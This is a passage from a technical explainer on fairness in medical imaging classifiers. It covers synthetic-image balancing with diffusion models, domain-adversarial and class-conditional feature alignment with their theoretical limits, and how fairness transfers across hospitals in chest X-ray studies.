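The race of the patients in the retinopathy results is also uncertain, because the public release of EyePACS does not record it. One clinician, a co-author, used pigment, vessel width and optic disc shape to label 1,555 images as coming from lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people, or as indeterminate. Burlina and colleagues discarded the indeterminate images and trained a classifier to label the rest of the collection. The classifier agreed with the clinician 89% of the time, but nobody could check either set of labels against the patients themselves.

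One of the dataset's designers later told the researchers that African Americans with referable retinopathy made up about 1.3% of it, but the 6,291 additional images alone make up about 7%. The "darker-skin" group must therefore contain many other people, or many labelling errors. Leaving out the indeterminate cases also made the two groups more distinct than they are in a clinic, where pigmentation overlaps widely between ethnic groups, as Rajesh and colleagues found.

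### Diffusion models in three fields

Later researchers mostly replaced StyleGAN with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The developer can specify what the picture should show, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs, rather than having to edit a finished image.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues tested this approach on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They generated equal numbers of images for each group but kept the original proportions of diagnoses, then trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together. The Johns Hopkins method, by contrast, generated only images of diseased retinas.

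For chest X-rays, both the generator and the classifier were trained on 201,055 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested on 17,723 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). No NIH images were used in training, so this was source-only training. On the NIH images, mean AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% relative to the baseline, and the AUC gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. The racial gap shrank by 31.7% on new CheXpert images, but the NIH collection has no race labels, so it is unknown whether that gap would also have shrunk there.

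The skin experiment used labelled cases from the United States and unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, which makes it domain adaptation without target labels. The researchers limited one sex to at most 100 labelled training images. With synthetic images, sensitivity for three skin cancers on the Australian photographs was 63.5% higher than the baseline's, and the gap between the sexes was less than a seventh as large. This was a favourable test, because the sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in the Australian set. The benefit also depended on how scarce the data were, as Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) mention in an earlier version of the paper that synthetic images caused a minor decline in performance when the training data were less skewed.

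The task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from five hospitals. The groups were hospitals, not demographic groups. Training with both synthetic images and random colour changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% relative to a model trained with neither, but by only 3.2% relative to a model trained with colour changes alone. Colour changes alone, a much simpler method, therefore gave most of the improvement.

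### Balancing more groups at once

The approach depends on the generator depicting every group equally well. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, call the failure to do this the imbalanced generator problem. In their chest X-rays from Boston, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training images each. If the generator depicts these patients badly, the classifier trains on inaccurate images of the people the approach is meant to help.

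Their generator, CompDiff, encodes age, sex and race separately and then combines them. It can apply what it learns about old age from all older patients, for example, to images of Asian women over 80. To test this, the researchers removed 16 combinations of these attributes from the training data, eight at a time, and used the generator to produce images of them. They compared these images with real X-rays by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a pretrained network. CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than those of two rival generators for all 16 combinations, although its average advantage over one rival, FairDiffusion, was not statistically clear. Two radiologists, who did not know where the images came from, also rated CompDiff's images highest of the three for realistic anatomy.

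Ibrahim and colleagues tackled an easier problem than the Johns Hopkins studies did. They removed combinations of age, sex and race, so their generator still saw disease in patients of every race. It did not have to guess how a disease looks in a group where it had seen only healthy people. They also generated fundus images, but they removed combinations and trained classifiers only for chest X-rays. CompDiff lost one of 29 comparisons of image quality, which covered each group and the overall results. The loss was on fundus images of Black patients.

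*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic images to balance datasets of skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, and steered the generator with physicians' preferences. It reports fairness improvements of 95.9%, 80.0% and 35.2%. These figures combine several measures, including demographic parity, which is a poor measure of fairness in diagnosis. The method also reweights the classifier's training examples, so the synthetic images may account for only part of the improvement.

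The ratio of synthetic to real images matters too. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with 40,000 synthetic scan slices, balanced across ten groups by sex and age. Adding them to 40,000 real slices raised the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) from 0.17 to 0.31 for the worst-served group, and from 0.78 to 0.85 on average. Adding them to only 500 real slices made the classifier worse, because the flaws in the synthetic images outweighed the real data. *CIPHER* (2026), which used synthetic chest X-rays and skin images, found that equal numbers of real and synthetic images gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

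Developers can also train on synthetic and real images in separate stages. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) proposes training first on balanced synthetic X-rays and then on real ones, so that the model's final adjustments come from real patients. Ibrahim and colleagues report better classification when they trained in this order using CompDiff's synthetic images.

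Balancing also works outside imaging. In *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic hospital records, and predictions of death in hospital improved for every group while the gaps between groups narrowed. The records contained diagnosis codes and test results, though, so the generator did not have to produce images of lesions.

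### Invented and missing lesions

A synthetic image can mislead a model if it shows marks that no disease produces, or if it has a disease label but no visible disease. Ktena and colleagues warn that incorrect images can lead a classifier to make confident mistakes about the groups those images were meant to represent. Li and colleagues show an example from a competing generator, which produced something like ear cartilage where a skin lesion should have been.

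Small lesions seem to be the harder problem in retinal images. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, trained a diffusion model on photographs of 72,559 eyes from screening in south-east London. The developer could specify age, sex, ethnicity and the presence of mild retinopathy for each generated image. When the developer specified mild retinopathy, the model often produced retinas that graders considered healthy. Microaneurysms, the only lesions in the mildest grade, may be too small for it to draw. Choosing Black or South Asian ethnicity made the retina darker, as intended, but sometimes also turned a left eye into a right eye or the reverse.

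The researchers used the images to help a second model predict who would develop referable disease within two years. Only 1,351 of the training eyes had developed it, compared with 71,208 that had not. Adding twice as many synthetic cases as real ones raised AUC on new London patients from 0.827 to 0.845 or 0.851 (the article gives both figures). In Birmingham, where 23% of the patients were South Asian, compared with 7% in London, AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.717. The fall was not statistically significant, and the Birmingham set had fewer than 60 cases, so the safest conclusion is that the gain did not carry over. The study also doesn't show whether synthetic images can narrow an ethnic gap, because the synthetic cases copied the ethnic mix of the real London ones and the article gives no results by ethnicity.

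A synthetic image may show a realistic lesion that is wrong for the group it is meant to represent. Editing a white patient's retina to look darker keeps that patient's form of the disease. Burlina and colleagues acknowledge that some diseases appear differently in people of Asian, European and African descent, and that editing latent vectors may not capture those differences. They also noticed that their edits mostly changed the pigment and had little effect on the vessels or the optic disc, although the clinician had used all three to define the group.

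The generator may also leave artefacts in every image. In the retinopathy study, all the diseased retinas of darker-skinned people in the new training set were synthetic, and all the healthy ones were real. A model could have told them apart by the artefacts and learned little about lesions. It would miss the disease in real photographs, which have no such artefacts. The study did not test for this, but it could help explain why the retrained models still overlooked about half of the real cases. Nderitu and colleagues also generated only positive cases. Generating healthy and diseased images in their natural proportions, as Ktena and colleagues did, makes the artefacts less useful for telling the two apart.

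Researchers check their synthetic images in several ways, each with its own weakness. The easiest is to run another classifier on the images and see whether it detects the intended disease. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) describes a dataset with 2,616 training images of referable glaucoma, to which the researchers added 75,921 synthetic ones. A classifier detected glaucoma in 93.2% of one generator's images. If it was right about the rest, more than 5,000 synthetic images had the wrong label, nearly twice the number of real glaucoma images. The check is even weaker for a missing group, because the classifier wasn't trained on images of the disease in that group either.

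Fréchet inception distance compares whole collections of images, so it can miss small errors even when every image has one. Nderitu and colleagues' synthetic retinal images had a low distance of 9.3, yet in a blinded test a senior grader correctly identified all 50 synthetic and all 50 real images. A junior grader spotted only 28% of the synthetic ones. The graders mentioned unnaturally straight vessels and branches that made no anatomical sense.

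Experts can also judge whether synthetic images show the intended disease. Three dermatologists reviewed the synthetic skin images in Ktena and colleagues' study and found half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, close to the 54% that a larger panel achieved on real photographs. Li and colleagues showed experts pairs of images, one real and one generated, and asked which better matched the features of a disease. The experts chose the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans. A high score is only partly reassuring, because the generator may produce textbook cases and omit the unusual ones that clinicians also have to recognize. The two Johns Hopkins papers report no expert grading of the edited retinal images.

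The most direct check is to test the retrained model on real patients from the missing group who have the disease. Burlina and Joshi could do this because they had removed those patients from the training data themselves and still had their photographs. A developer who has no images of such patients must find some before knowing whether the synthetic ones helped, and the wide intervals in the retinopathy study suggest that a handful would be too few.

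## What does matching features across groups guarantee?

A developer can change what the model learns from existing images instead of adding new ones. Alignment methods do this by training the feature extractor so that its features have the same distribution in every group or at every site. One such method is adversarial training, which raised accuracy more than synthetic images did in the retinal experiments by Paul and colleagues. Matching features across all patients together makes the model refer the same share of every group. Matching them separately for sick and healthy patients gives every group the same error rates, but the model can still make many errors with either approach.

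### The domain-adversarial network

The best-known alignment method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They designed it for a developer who has labelled images from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. It adds one component to an ordinary classifier, a second head that guesses which site an image came from. Each training step works as follows:

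1. The feature extractor turns a batch of source and target images into features.
2. The disease head predicts a diagnosis for the source images, and the site head guesses the site of every image.
3. Each head adjusts its own weights to make fewer mistakes.
4. The feature extractor adjusts its weights to help the disease head and hinder the site head.

The whole procedure uses one loss function:

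E = (1/n) Σ L_disease − α [ (1/n) Σ L_site(source) + (1/n′) Σ L_site(target) ]

Here n and n′ are the numbers of source and target images. L_disease is the negative logarithm of the probability that the disease head assigns to the correct diagnosis, and L_site is the same for the site head. The feature extractor and the disease head are trained to minimize E, while the site head is trained to maximize it. The weight α sets how much the feature extractor's training favors making the site hard to predict over diagnosing correctly. At α = 0, the feature extractor is trained only on the disease loss.

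A gradient reversal layer lets standard software do all this in one pass. It sits between the feature extractor and the site head and passes the features forward unchanged. When the correction signal (the gradient) comes back from the site head, the layer multiplies it by −1, so training changes the feature extractor to make the site harder to guess.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated the effect with 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents and an unlabelled target set of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all of them correctly.

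To use DANN for fairness, a developer replaces the site with sex or race. The diagnoses are then usually known for every group, which makes a conditional version (CDANN) possible. It compares only patients with the same diagnosis, for example by giving the sick and the healthy a group head each:

E = disease loss − α (group loss among the sick + group loss among the healthy)

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) develops this approach for demographic groups. It is harder to use between clinics, because the target images have no diagnoses. The developer has to use the model's own predictions instead, which are least reliable where the model most needs adapting.

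Alignment can also work without a second head. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two groups' features directly, and training adds that distance to the loss as a penalty. If u and u′ are features of patients in one group, v and v′ are features of patients in the other, and k is a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, then

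MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v)

If the two groups' features have the same distribution, patients resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, and the terms of the penalty cancel. The class-conditional version calculates the penalty separately for sick and healthy patients.

### What the theory says about a new clinic

Much of the case for alignment rests on a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h from a given family, it states that, with high probability,

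err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + C + λ

- err_T(h) and err_S(h) are the classifier's error rates in the target and the source.
- D(S, T) is the distance between the two sets of images. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images.
- C allows for estimating that distance from a limited sample. It shrinks with more images and grows with the flexibility of the family.
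- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of D, that rate is at most ½ D higher than their disagreement rate in the source. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from C.

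A developer can estimate the distance without diagnoses by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. Ganin and colleagues use the approximation 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is that classifier's error rate. It gives 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. DANN's site head also learns to tell source from target, so DANN is trained to reduce the source error and the distance together. For a network with millions of weights trained on a few thousand images, C alone would exceed 1, so the theorem can guide the design of methods but can't usefully predict the error rate.

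The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure λ without target diagnoses, and alignment can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how alignment can do this, using an example in which each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ show disease. Target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ show disease. The rule "sick if between −½ and 1½" classifies every image correctly at both sites.

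Alignment can add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no site head could tell them apart. But the sick source patients are now above ½ and the sick target patients are below it. Any rule that classifies a number correctly at one site misclassifies it at the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. This alignment reduces the distance to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1.

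The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, whenever prevalence differs between sites. If the features have the same distribution at both sites, the model must make the same share of positive predictions at both. For example, the share of images labelled "No Finding" differs by 29.8 percentage points between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so a model with perfectly matched features and no errors on CheXpert would mislabel at least that share of the MIMIC-CXR images. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that pursue both matched features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that in digit-recognition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, target accuracy rose quickly early in training and later fell, even as source accuracy kept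 improving. The decline was stronger when the digits' frequencies differed more between source and target. A developer without target diagnoses would not see it.

Adaptation requires some assumption about the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that adaptation is impossible in general if the source and target images do not overlap and nothing else is known about how they are related.

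### Why a bound on average error does not limit the gap

Even a tight bound on target error would say little about fairness, because the error rate is an average over patients. If group B makes up 10% of a clinic's patients,

err_T = 0.9 × err_A + 0.1 × err_B

An overall error rate of 5% could mean 5% in both groups or, if group B makes up 10% of patients, no errors in group A and 50% in group B. Zhao and Gordon (2019) make this point in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The overall rate also combines missed disease with false alarms, so if 10% of patients are sick, a model with a 5% error rate could be missing half of them.

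Applying the theorem to each group separately would help in principle, but each group would need its own source error, distance and λ. Matching the pooled images of two clinics does not ensure that each group's images match. The features of women in the target could line up with those of men in the source, and a site head without access to patients' sex would not detect the mismatch.

### Two kinds of alignment

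Matching features across sites does not equalize groups, so a developer may match features across groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues work out what this guarantees in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026). Let F be the features, A the patient's group and Y the recorded diagnosis.

- Marginal alignment means P(F given A) = P(F), so the features have the same distribution in every group.
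- Class-conditional alignment means P(F given Y, A) = P(F given Y), so they have the same distribution among the sick of every group, and among the healthy of every group.

Marginal alignment implies demographic parity. The prediction Ŷ depends only on the features F, so if F has the same distribution in every group A, Ŷ does too, and so P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1).

Class-conditional alignment implies equalized odds. Applying the same argument to patients with the same diagnosis gives P(Ŷ = 1 given Y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y), so sensitivity (Y = 1) and specificity (Y = 0) are equal across groups.

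Both proofs assume that all groups share one disease head and one threshold, and that the recorded diagnoses are correct. If doctors overlooked disease in one group, class-conditional alignment equalizes how well the model agrees with their records across groups, but not how well it detects disease.

Only class-conditional alignment keeps its fairness guarantee when a group's prevalence changes. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both men and women refers 24% of each group if 20% of each are sick. If 40% of the women at a new clinic are sick, but sick people and healthy people each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity do not change, so equalized odds still holds. But the model now refers 38% of the women and 24% of the men, which violates demographic parity. In one of Parikh and colleagues' tests on tabular data (records without images), increasing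 the difference in prevalence raised the demographic parity gap of a marginally aligned model from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized odds gap of a class-conditionally aligned model stayed between 0.03 and 0.05. The guarantee does not cover changes in how sick and healthy people look, such as those caused by a new camera, so experiments are needed to find out how aligned models perform at other hospitals.

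### The cost of equal referral rates

When prevalence differs, demographic parity forces a model to make errors. Suppose a model refers a share r of both men and women, and the shares who are sick are π_m and π_w. A group's referral rate can differ from its prevalence only if the model misclassifies at least that many of its members. If e_m and e_w are the error rates, then

e_m ≥ |π_m − r| and e_w ≥ |π_w − r|, so e_m + e_w ≥ |π_m − π_w|

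Zhao and Gordon proved this bound for every method that achieves demographic parity. In Parikh and colleagues' chest X-ray test set for oedema (fluid in the lungs), 30.9% of the men's images and 20.5% of the women's were positive. With demographic parity on this test set, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 10.4%, so at least one must be 5.2% or more.

The bound doesn't determine which sex the errors fall on. A model that flagged 20.5% of each sex could classify every woman correctly, but it would miss at least a third of the sick men. If it flagged 30.9% of each, it could classify every man correctly but would wrongly flag at least 13% of the healthy women.

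The bound matters most for nearly perfect models. With 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both sexes, the two sexes' error rates add up to 40%, far above the minimum. Demographic parity might reduce overall accuracy only slightly in this case, because the model can trade some existing errors for others.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups, matching their features brings their overall error rates closer together. However, groups with equal overall error rates can still have unequal sensitivity, as they did in the Johns Hopkins retinopathy study.

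### Conflicts with the other fairness measures

Marginal alignment generally rules out equalized odds when prevalence differs. A group's referral rate is

r = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity but different disease prevalence π, their referral rates can be equal only when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. Such a model refers sick and healthy people equally often, so it is useless for diagnosis.

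Class-conditional alignment avoids that conflict but prevents the scores from being calibrated in every group. It gives a score the same likelihood ratio in each group, but the underlying odds of disease still differ between groups, so by Bayes' rule the risks at that score differ too. In the oedema test set, a score with a likelihood ratio of 4 would mean a risk of 64% for a man and 51% for a woman, so the single risk the model predicts for both must be wrong for at least one of them.

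The conflict is less severe for a clinic that needs only a yes-or-no referral. Parikh and colleagues point out that scores can be calibrated in each group and still give equal error rates once someone sets a threshold. Matching features is a much stricter requirement than matching error rates at one threshold, so a developer who wants only equal error rates may do better to adjust the thresholds, which requires knowing each patient's group.

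Class-conditional alignment can also erase clinical detail. Suppose 80% of the men with referable retinopathy have severe disease, compared with 40% of the women. To make the features of sick men and sick women match, the feature extractor must represent some women's moderate disease the same way as men's severe disease. The referral decision may still be right, but nobody could use those features to decide who needs treatment first.

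### The oedema experiment

Parikh and colleagues tested these arguments on CheXpert. To widen the difference in prevalence, they removed half of the positive images of women from both the training and the test data. The oedema test set had 35,078 images of 12,551 patients. They aligned the features using fair normalizing flows, which are reversible transformations trained to make the groups' feature distributions match. The results below are averages over three training runs at the strongest setting.

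| Measure | Ordinary training | Marginal alignment | Class-conditional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Calibration intercept gap | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| AUC for recovering sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Each method nearly achieved the equality that the theory links it to, with almost no loss of AUC, but both badly damaged calibration. The calibration intercept for each sex is the shift in the model's log-odds that would make its average predicted risk correct for that sex, and the gap is the difference between the two shifts. After marginal alignment, the average predicted risk was 6.9 percentage points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. After class-conditional alignment, it was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too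 low for men.

The damage from class-conditional alignment is close to what Bayes' rule predicts. The difference between the sexes' log-odds of oedema is ln[(0.309/0.691) / (0.205/0.795)] = 0.55, and the measured gap was 0.58. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the predicted gap is 0.72 and the measured gap was 0.74. The loss of calibration therefore looks like a consequence of the alignment rather than a fault in the training.

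Marginal alignment narrowed the equalized odds gap in the X-rays, although it was the wrong method for that purpose. It widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets, for example from 0.05 to 0.31 in Dutch census data and from 0.28 to 0.40 in American income data. In the fifth, on reoffending, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Prevalence differed between the groups by about 42 points in the Dutch data, four times the difference in the X-rays. Differences in prevalence can't fully explain these results, because the gap narrowed in the reoffending data, where prevalence differed by about 30 points, but widened in a set of Taiwanese credit records, where it differed by only 13.

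As marginal alignment for oedema grew stronger, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at the middle setting, then rose to 0.05 at the strongest. The ordinary model probably relied too heavily on sex and so flagged men too often, whether or not they were sick. Reducing that tendency brought the error rates for men and women closer together, but continuing until referral rates were equal moved them apart in the opposite direction.

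Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal over class-conditional alignment, but their own figures are less clear-cut. At the middle setting, marginal alignment left an equalized odds gap of 0.019 for oedema and 0.010 for cardiomegaly, compared with 0.016 and 0.014 for the strongest class-conditional alignment. It also harmed calibration slightly less. However, a developer would need diagnoses for both sexes to find that setting, and the balance would shift if prevalence changed.

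On tabular data, class-conditional alignment had a clearer advantage. It lowered AUC by at most 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for marginal alignment, and it narrowed the equalized odds gap in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, a small set of crime statistics, one group had too few examples for a reliable result.

The X-ray results are reported as gaps in sensitivity between the sexes, without the sensitivity for each sex, so the gaps may have narrowed partly because sensitivity fell for the better-served sex. The size of the gaps also depends on the decision threshold.

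### What stays in the features

No method in the main experiments removed all the group information. Parikh and colleagues checked by training new classifiers, called probes, to recover sex from the finished features. After the strongest alignment, the best probe still reached an AUC of about 0.6. Sex was harder to recover from the model's final score. After class-conditional alignment for oedema, the best probe reached an AUC of only 0.51 among patients with the same diagnosis. This helps explain why the error rates were nearly equal even though the features still contained information about sex.

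DANN and CDANN did much worse at hiding sex, which probes still recovered with an AUC of about 0.95, even though the equalized odds gap for oedema was only 0.03 for DANN and 0.07 for CDANN. The feature extractor is trained against only one group head, so a new classifier may find information that this head missed. Simple probes can miss it too. In several of the researchers' trials, a linear probe did no better than chance while a more flexible one identified sex easily.

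A small gap is therefore no evidence that a model has lost all information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many benefits credited to removing demographic information came from removing only some of it, which may keep a model from relying on group membership more than the diagnosis requires.

Removing more information about sex tended to lower diagnostic accuracy. In exploratory runs on oedema, with one training run per setting, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.84, and the best probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.96. MMD penalties lowered the probe's AUC to 0.51–0.65 and the oedema AUC to 0.80–0.82. Another method, Obliviator, reduced the probe to chance and the oedema AUC to about 0.75. Hiding sex completely does not guarantee a useful model, because a model that gives every patient the same score also does this but cannot distinguish patients with oedema from those without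 it.

Matching only the average scores was not enough to narrow the equalized odds gap. When the researchers made the two sexes' average scores equal within each outcome on the Dutch data, the gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than the ordinary model's 0.055. The distributions around those averages still differed.

### When removing group information can help

A clinic may care more about accuracy than about equality for its own sake. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether hiding group information can make diagnosis more accurate. They divide the information in an image into signs of the disease and signs of the group. They call a dataset unbiased if the signs of the group add nothing to the diagnosis once the signs of disease are known. In an unbiased set of skin photographs, for instance,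 knowing the colour of the surrounding skin would not help classify the lesion.

Their proof shows that alignment cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data come from the same distribution. Alignment is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. A well-trained model keeps such information only if it helps predict the label, so alignment can be effective only if the training data are biased. Alignment is harmless if it discards nothing that would help with the test patients, which requires the test data to be unbiased. Data from a single distribution cannot meet both requirements. The proof assumes that ordinary training has enough data to ignore irrelevant information. With too little data, alignment might still help by simplifying what the model has to learn.

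To see what happens when the distributions differ, Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin images and PAPILA, a set of fundus images for glaucoma. They left the test images unaltered and introduced one of three biases into one group's training images:

- They deleted half of the sick patients, which lowered the group's prevalence.
- They blurred the images of half of the sick patients, which changed how the disease looked.
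- They relabelled half of the sick patients as healthy, as if doctors had missed the disease.

With no bias added, adversarial alignment left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for both groups in every dataset, as expected from the proof. With bias added, alignment clearly raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when that group's images were blurred and a model could easily tell the groups apart. It gave little benefit when the bias was in prevalence or labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially lowered accuracy for both, perhaps because signs of the group were then harder to separate from signs of the disease. A class-conditional version showed the same trends.

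These results are consistent with those of Parikh and colleagues, who narrowed the gap even though they trained and tested on the same distribution. Their models became more equal across groups but slightly less accurate overall, and the proof by Jones and colleagues rules out a gain in accuracy but not in equality.

Coyner and colleagues' networks identified infants' race from retinal images almost perfectly, and this ease of telling groups apart favours alignment. The source of the bias matters just as much. Alignment is most likely to work if one group's training images came from a worse camera. It is unlikely to work if doctors missed disease in that group or if few of the group's sick patients had their eyes photographed.

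A developer can seldom test this. A fair comparison needs a biased training set and an unbiased test set, and, as Jones and colleagues note, anyone who had unbiased data could train on them and would not need alignment. The researchers instead treated the original datasets as unbiased and added biases to copies of them. But the originals probably have biases too, and real biases are unlikely to be as tidy as the added ones.

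## Does a model made fair at one hospital stay fair at the next?

A model made fair at one hospital often does not stay fair at the next. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, many using methods meant to narrow gaps between groups. They then tested the models on five datasets from elsewhere. In half of the combinations of finding and demographic attribute, a model's fairness in Boston was a weak or misleading guide to its fairness at other hospitals.

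They trained one model for every combination of four labels ("No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six algorithms, 12 sets of training options and three random starting points. For each attribute, they compared two groups: patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, White with Black patients, women with men, and White men with Black women. The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the model misses sick patients.

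One of the six algorithms is ordinary training. Two are the adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN, used here to try to hide the patient's group instead of the hospital. A fourth averages the network's weights during training and ignores groups. The other two, resampling and group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), give some patients more weight than others. None of the six uses images from the other hospitals, so all are source-only training.

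### Resampling and GroupDRO

Resampling changes how often each kind of patient appears in training. Suppose a training set has 1,000 older patients, 300 of them sick, and 1,000 younger ones, 100 of them sick. A model trained on random draws can learn that age predicts disease. A common form of resampling draws equally from the four combinations of age and diagnosis, so half of the patients drawn from each age group are sick and age no longer predicts disease. But each sick younger patient is then drawn nine times as often as each healthy younger one, and the model may memorize those 100 sick patients' images.

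GroupDRO adjusts the weights as training goes on. If L_g is the average loss in group g, it looks for the model that minimizes the largest L_g. Each step has three parts:

1. Calculate the loss in every group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η L_g), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

If two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and η = 1, their weights move to 40% and 60%. Developers normally use a much smaller η, so the weights shift gradually.

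GroupDRO's objective has no term for the gap between groups. It scores losses of 0.3 and 0.5 as better than losses of 0.55 in both groups because the highest loss is lower, so it does not reward harming one group merely to make the two equal. It also offers some protection at a new hospital. If the hospital has the same kinds of patients in different proportions, its average loss cannot exceed the loss in the worst group. The protection fails if a new scanner changes the images within a group. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) lists related methods that enforce fairness over a wider range of distributions close to the training data.

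Both methods depend on which groups the developer chooses. In tests reported in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), the gap arose because a separate attribute was correlated with the label in the training data. Compared with balancing the groups that had the gap, balancing the combinations of this attribute and the label raised worst-group accuracy by up to 0.21 and made the gap up to ten times smaller. With less suitable data, the methods may not help. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* found that both methods gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on two collections of face photographs.

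### Results in Boston

Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For cardiomegaly, the difference in missed disease between the oldest and youngest adults was about 20 points. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping AUC similar, while resampling narrowed gaps only in some cases. The results held when Yang and colleagues used the AUC of the worst-served group instead of overall AUC. This is some reassurance against levelling down, although AUC does not measure performance at a particular decision threshold.

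They also used probes to measure how much demographic information each model's features contained. Models whose features made the group easier to predict tended to have larger gaps. Across the five reported combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex to 0.82 for "No Finding" and age. This doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps, since a training option could affect both.

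For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration error between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Bayes' rule gives reason to expect a tradeoff like this when prevalence differs between groups. The fairer models also had lower average precision, which summarizes, across thresholds, the share of flagged patients who really have the label. A developer who checked only AUC and the gap in missed disease would have missed almost all of these differences.

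### Results at the other hospitals

Models that ranked high on AUC in Boston generally ranked high elsewhere, for every combination of label and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the model that was fairest in Boston would have worked. For pneumothorax and the combined attribute of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

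Even a correlation of 0.98 only means that the models keep roughly the same order, and all of them could still have larger gaps at the new hospital. For cardiomegaly and race, many of the models that best balanced AUC and fairness in Boston were no longer among the best elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, at the point that maximizes the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive predictions that are correct). A clinic can do that only if it has diagnoses for some of its own patients. Otherwise it has to keep the old threshold, which can fail badly, so these figures may not apply there. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images, had an AUC of 0.816 on an outside glaucoma dataset. But at the threshold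 fixed in advance, it flagged nearly everyone, with a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 8.1%.

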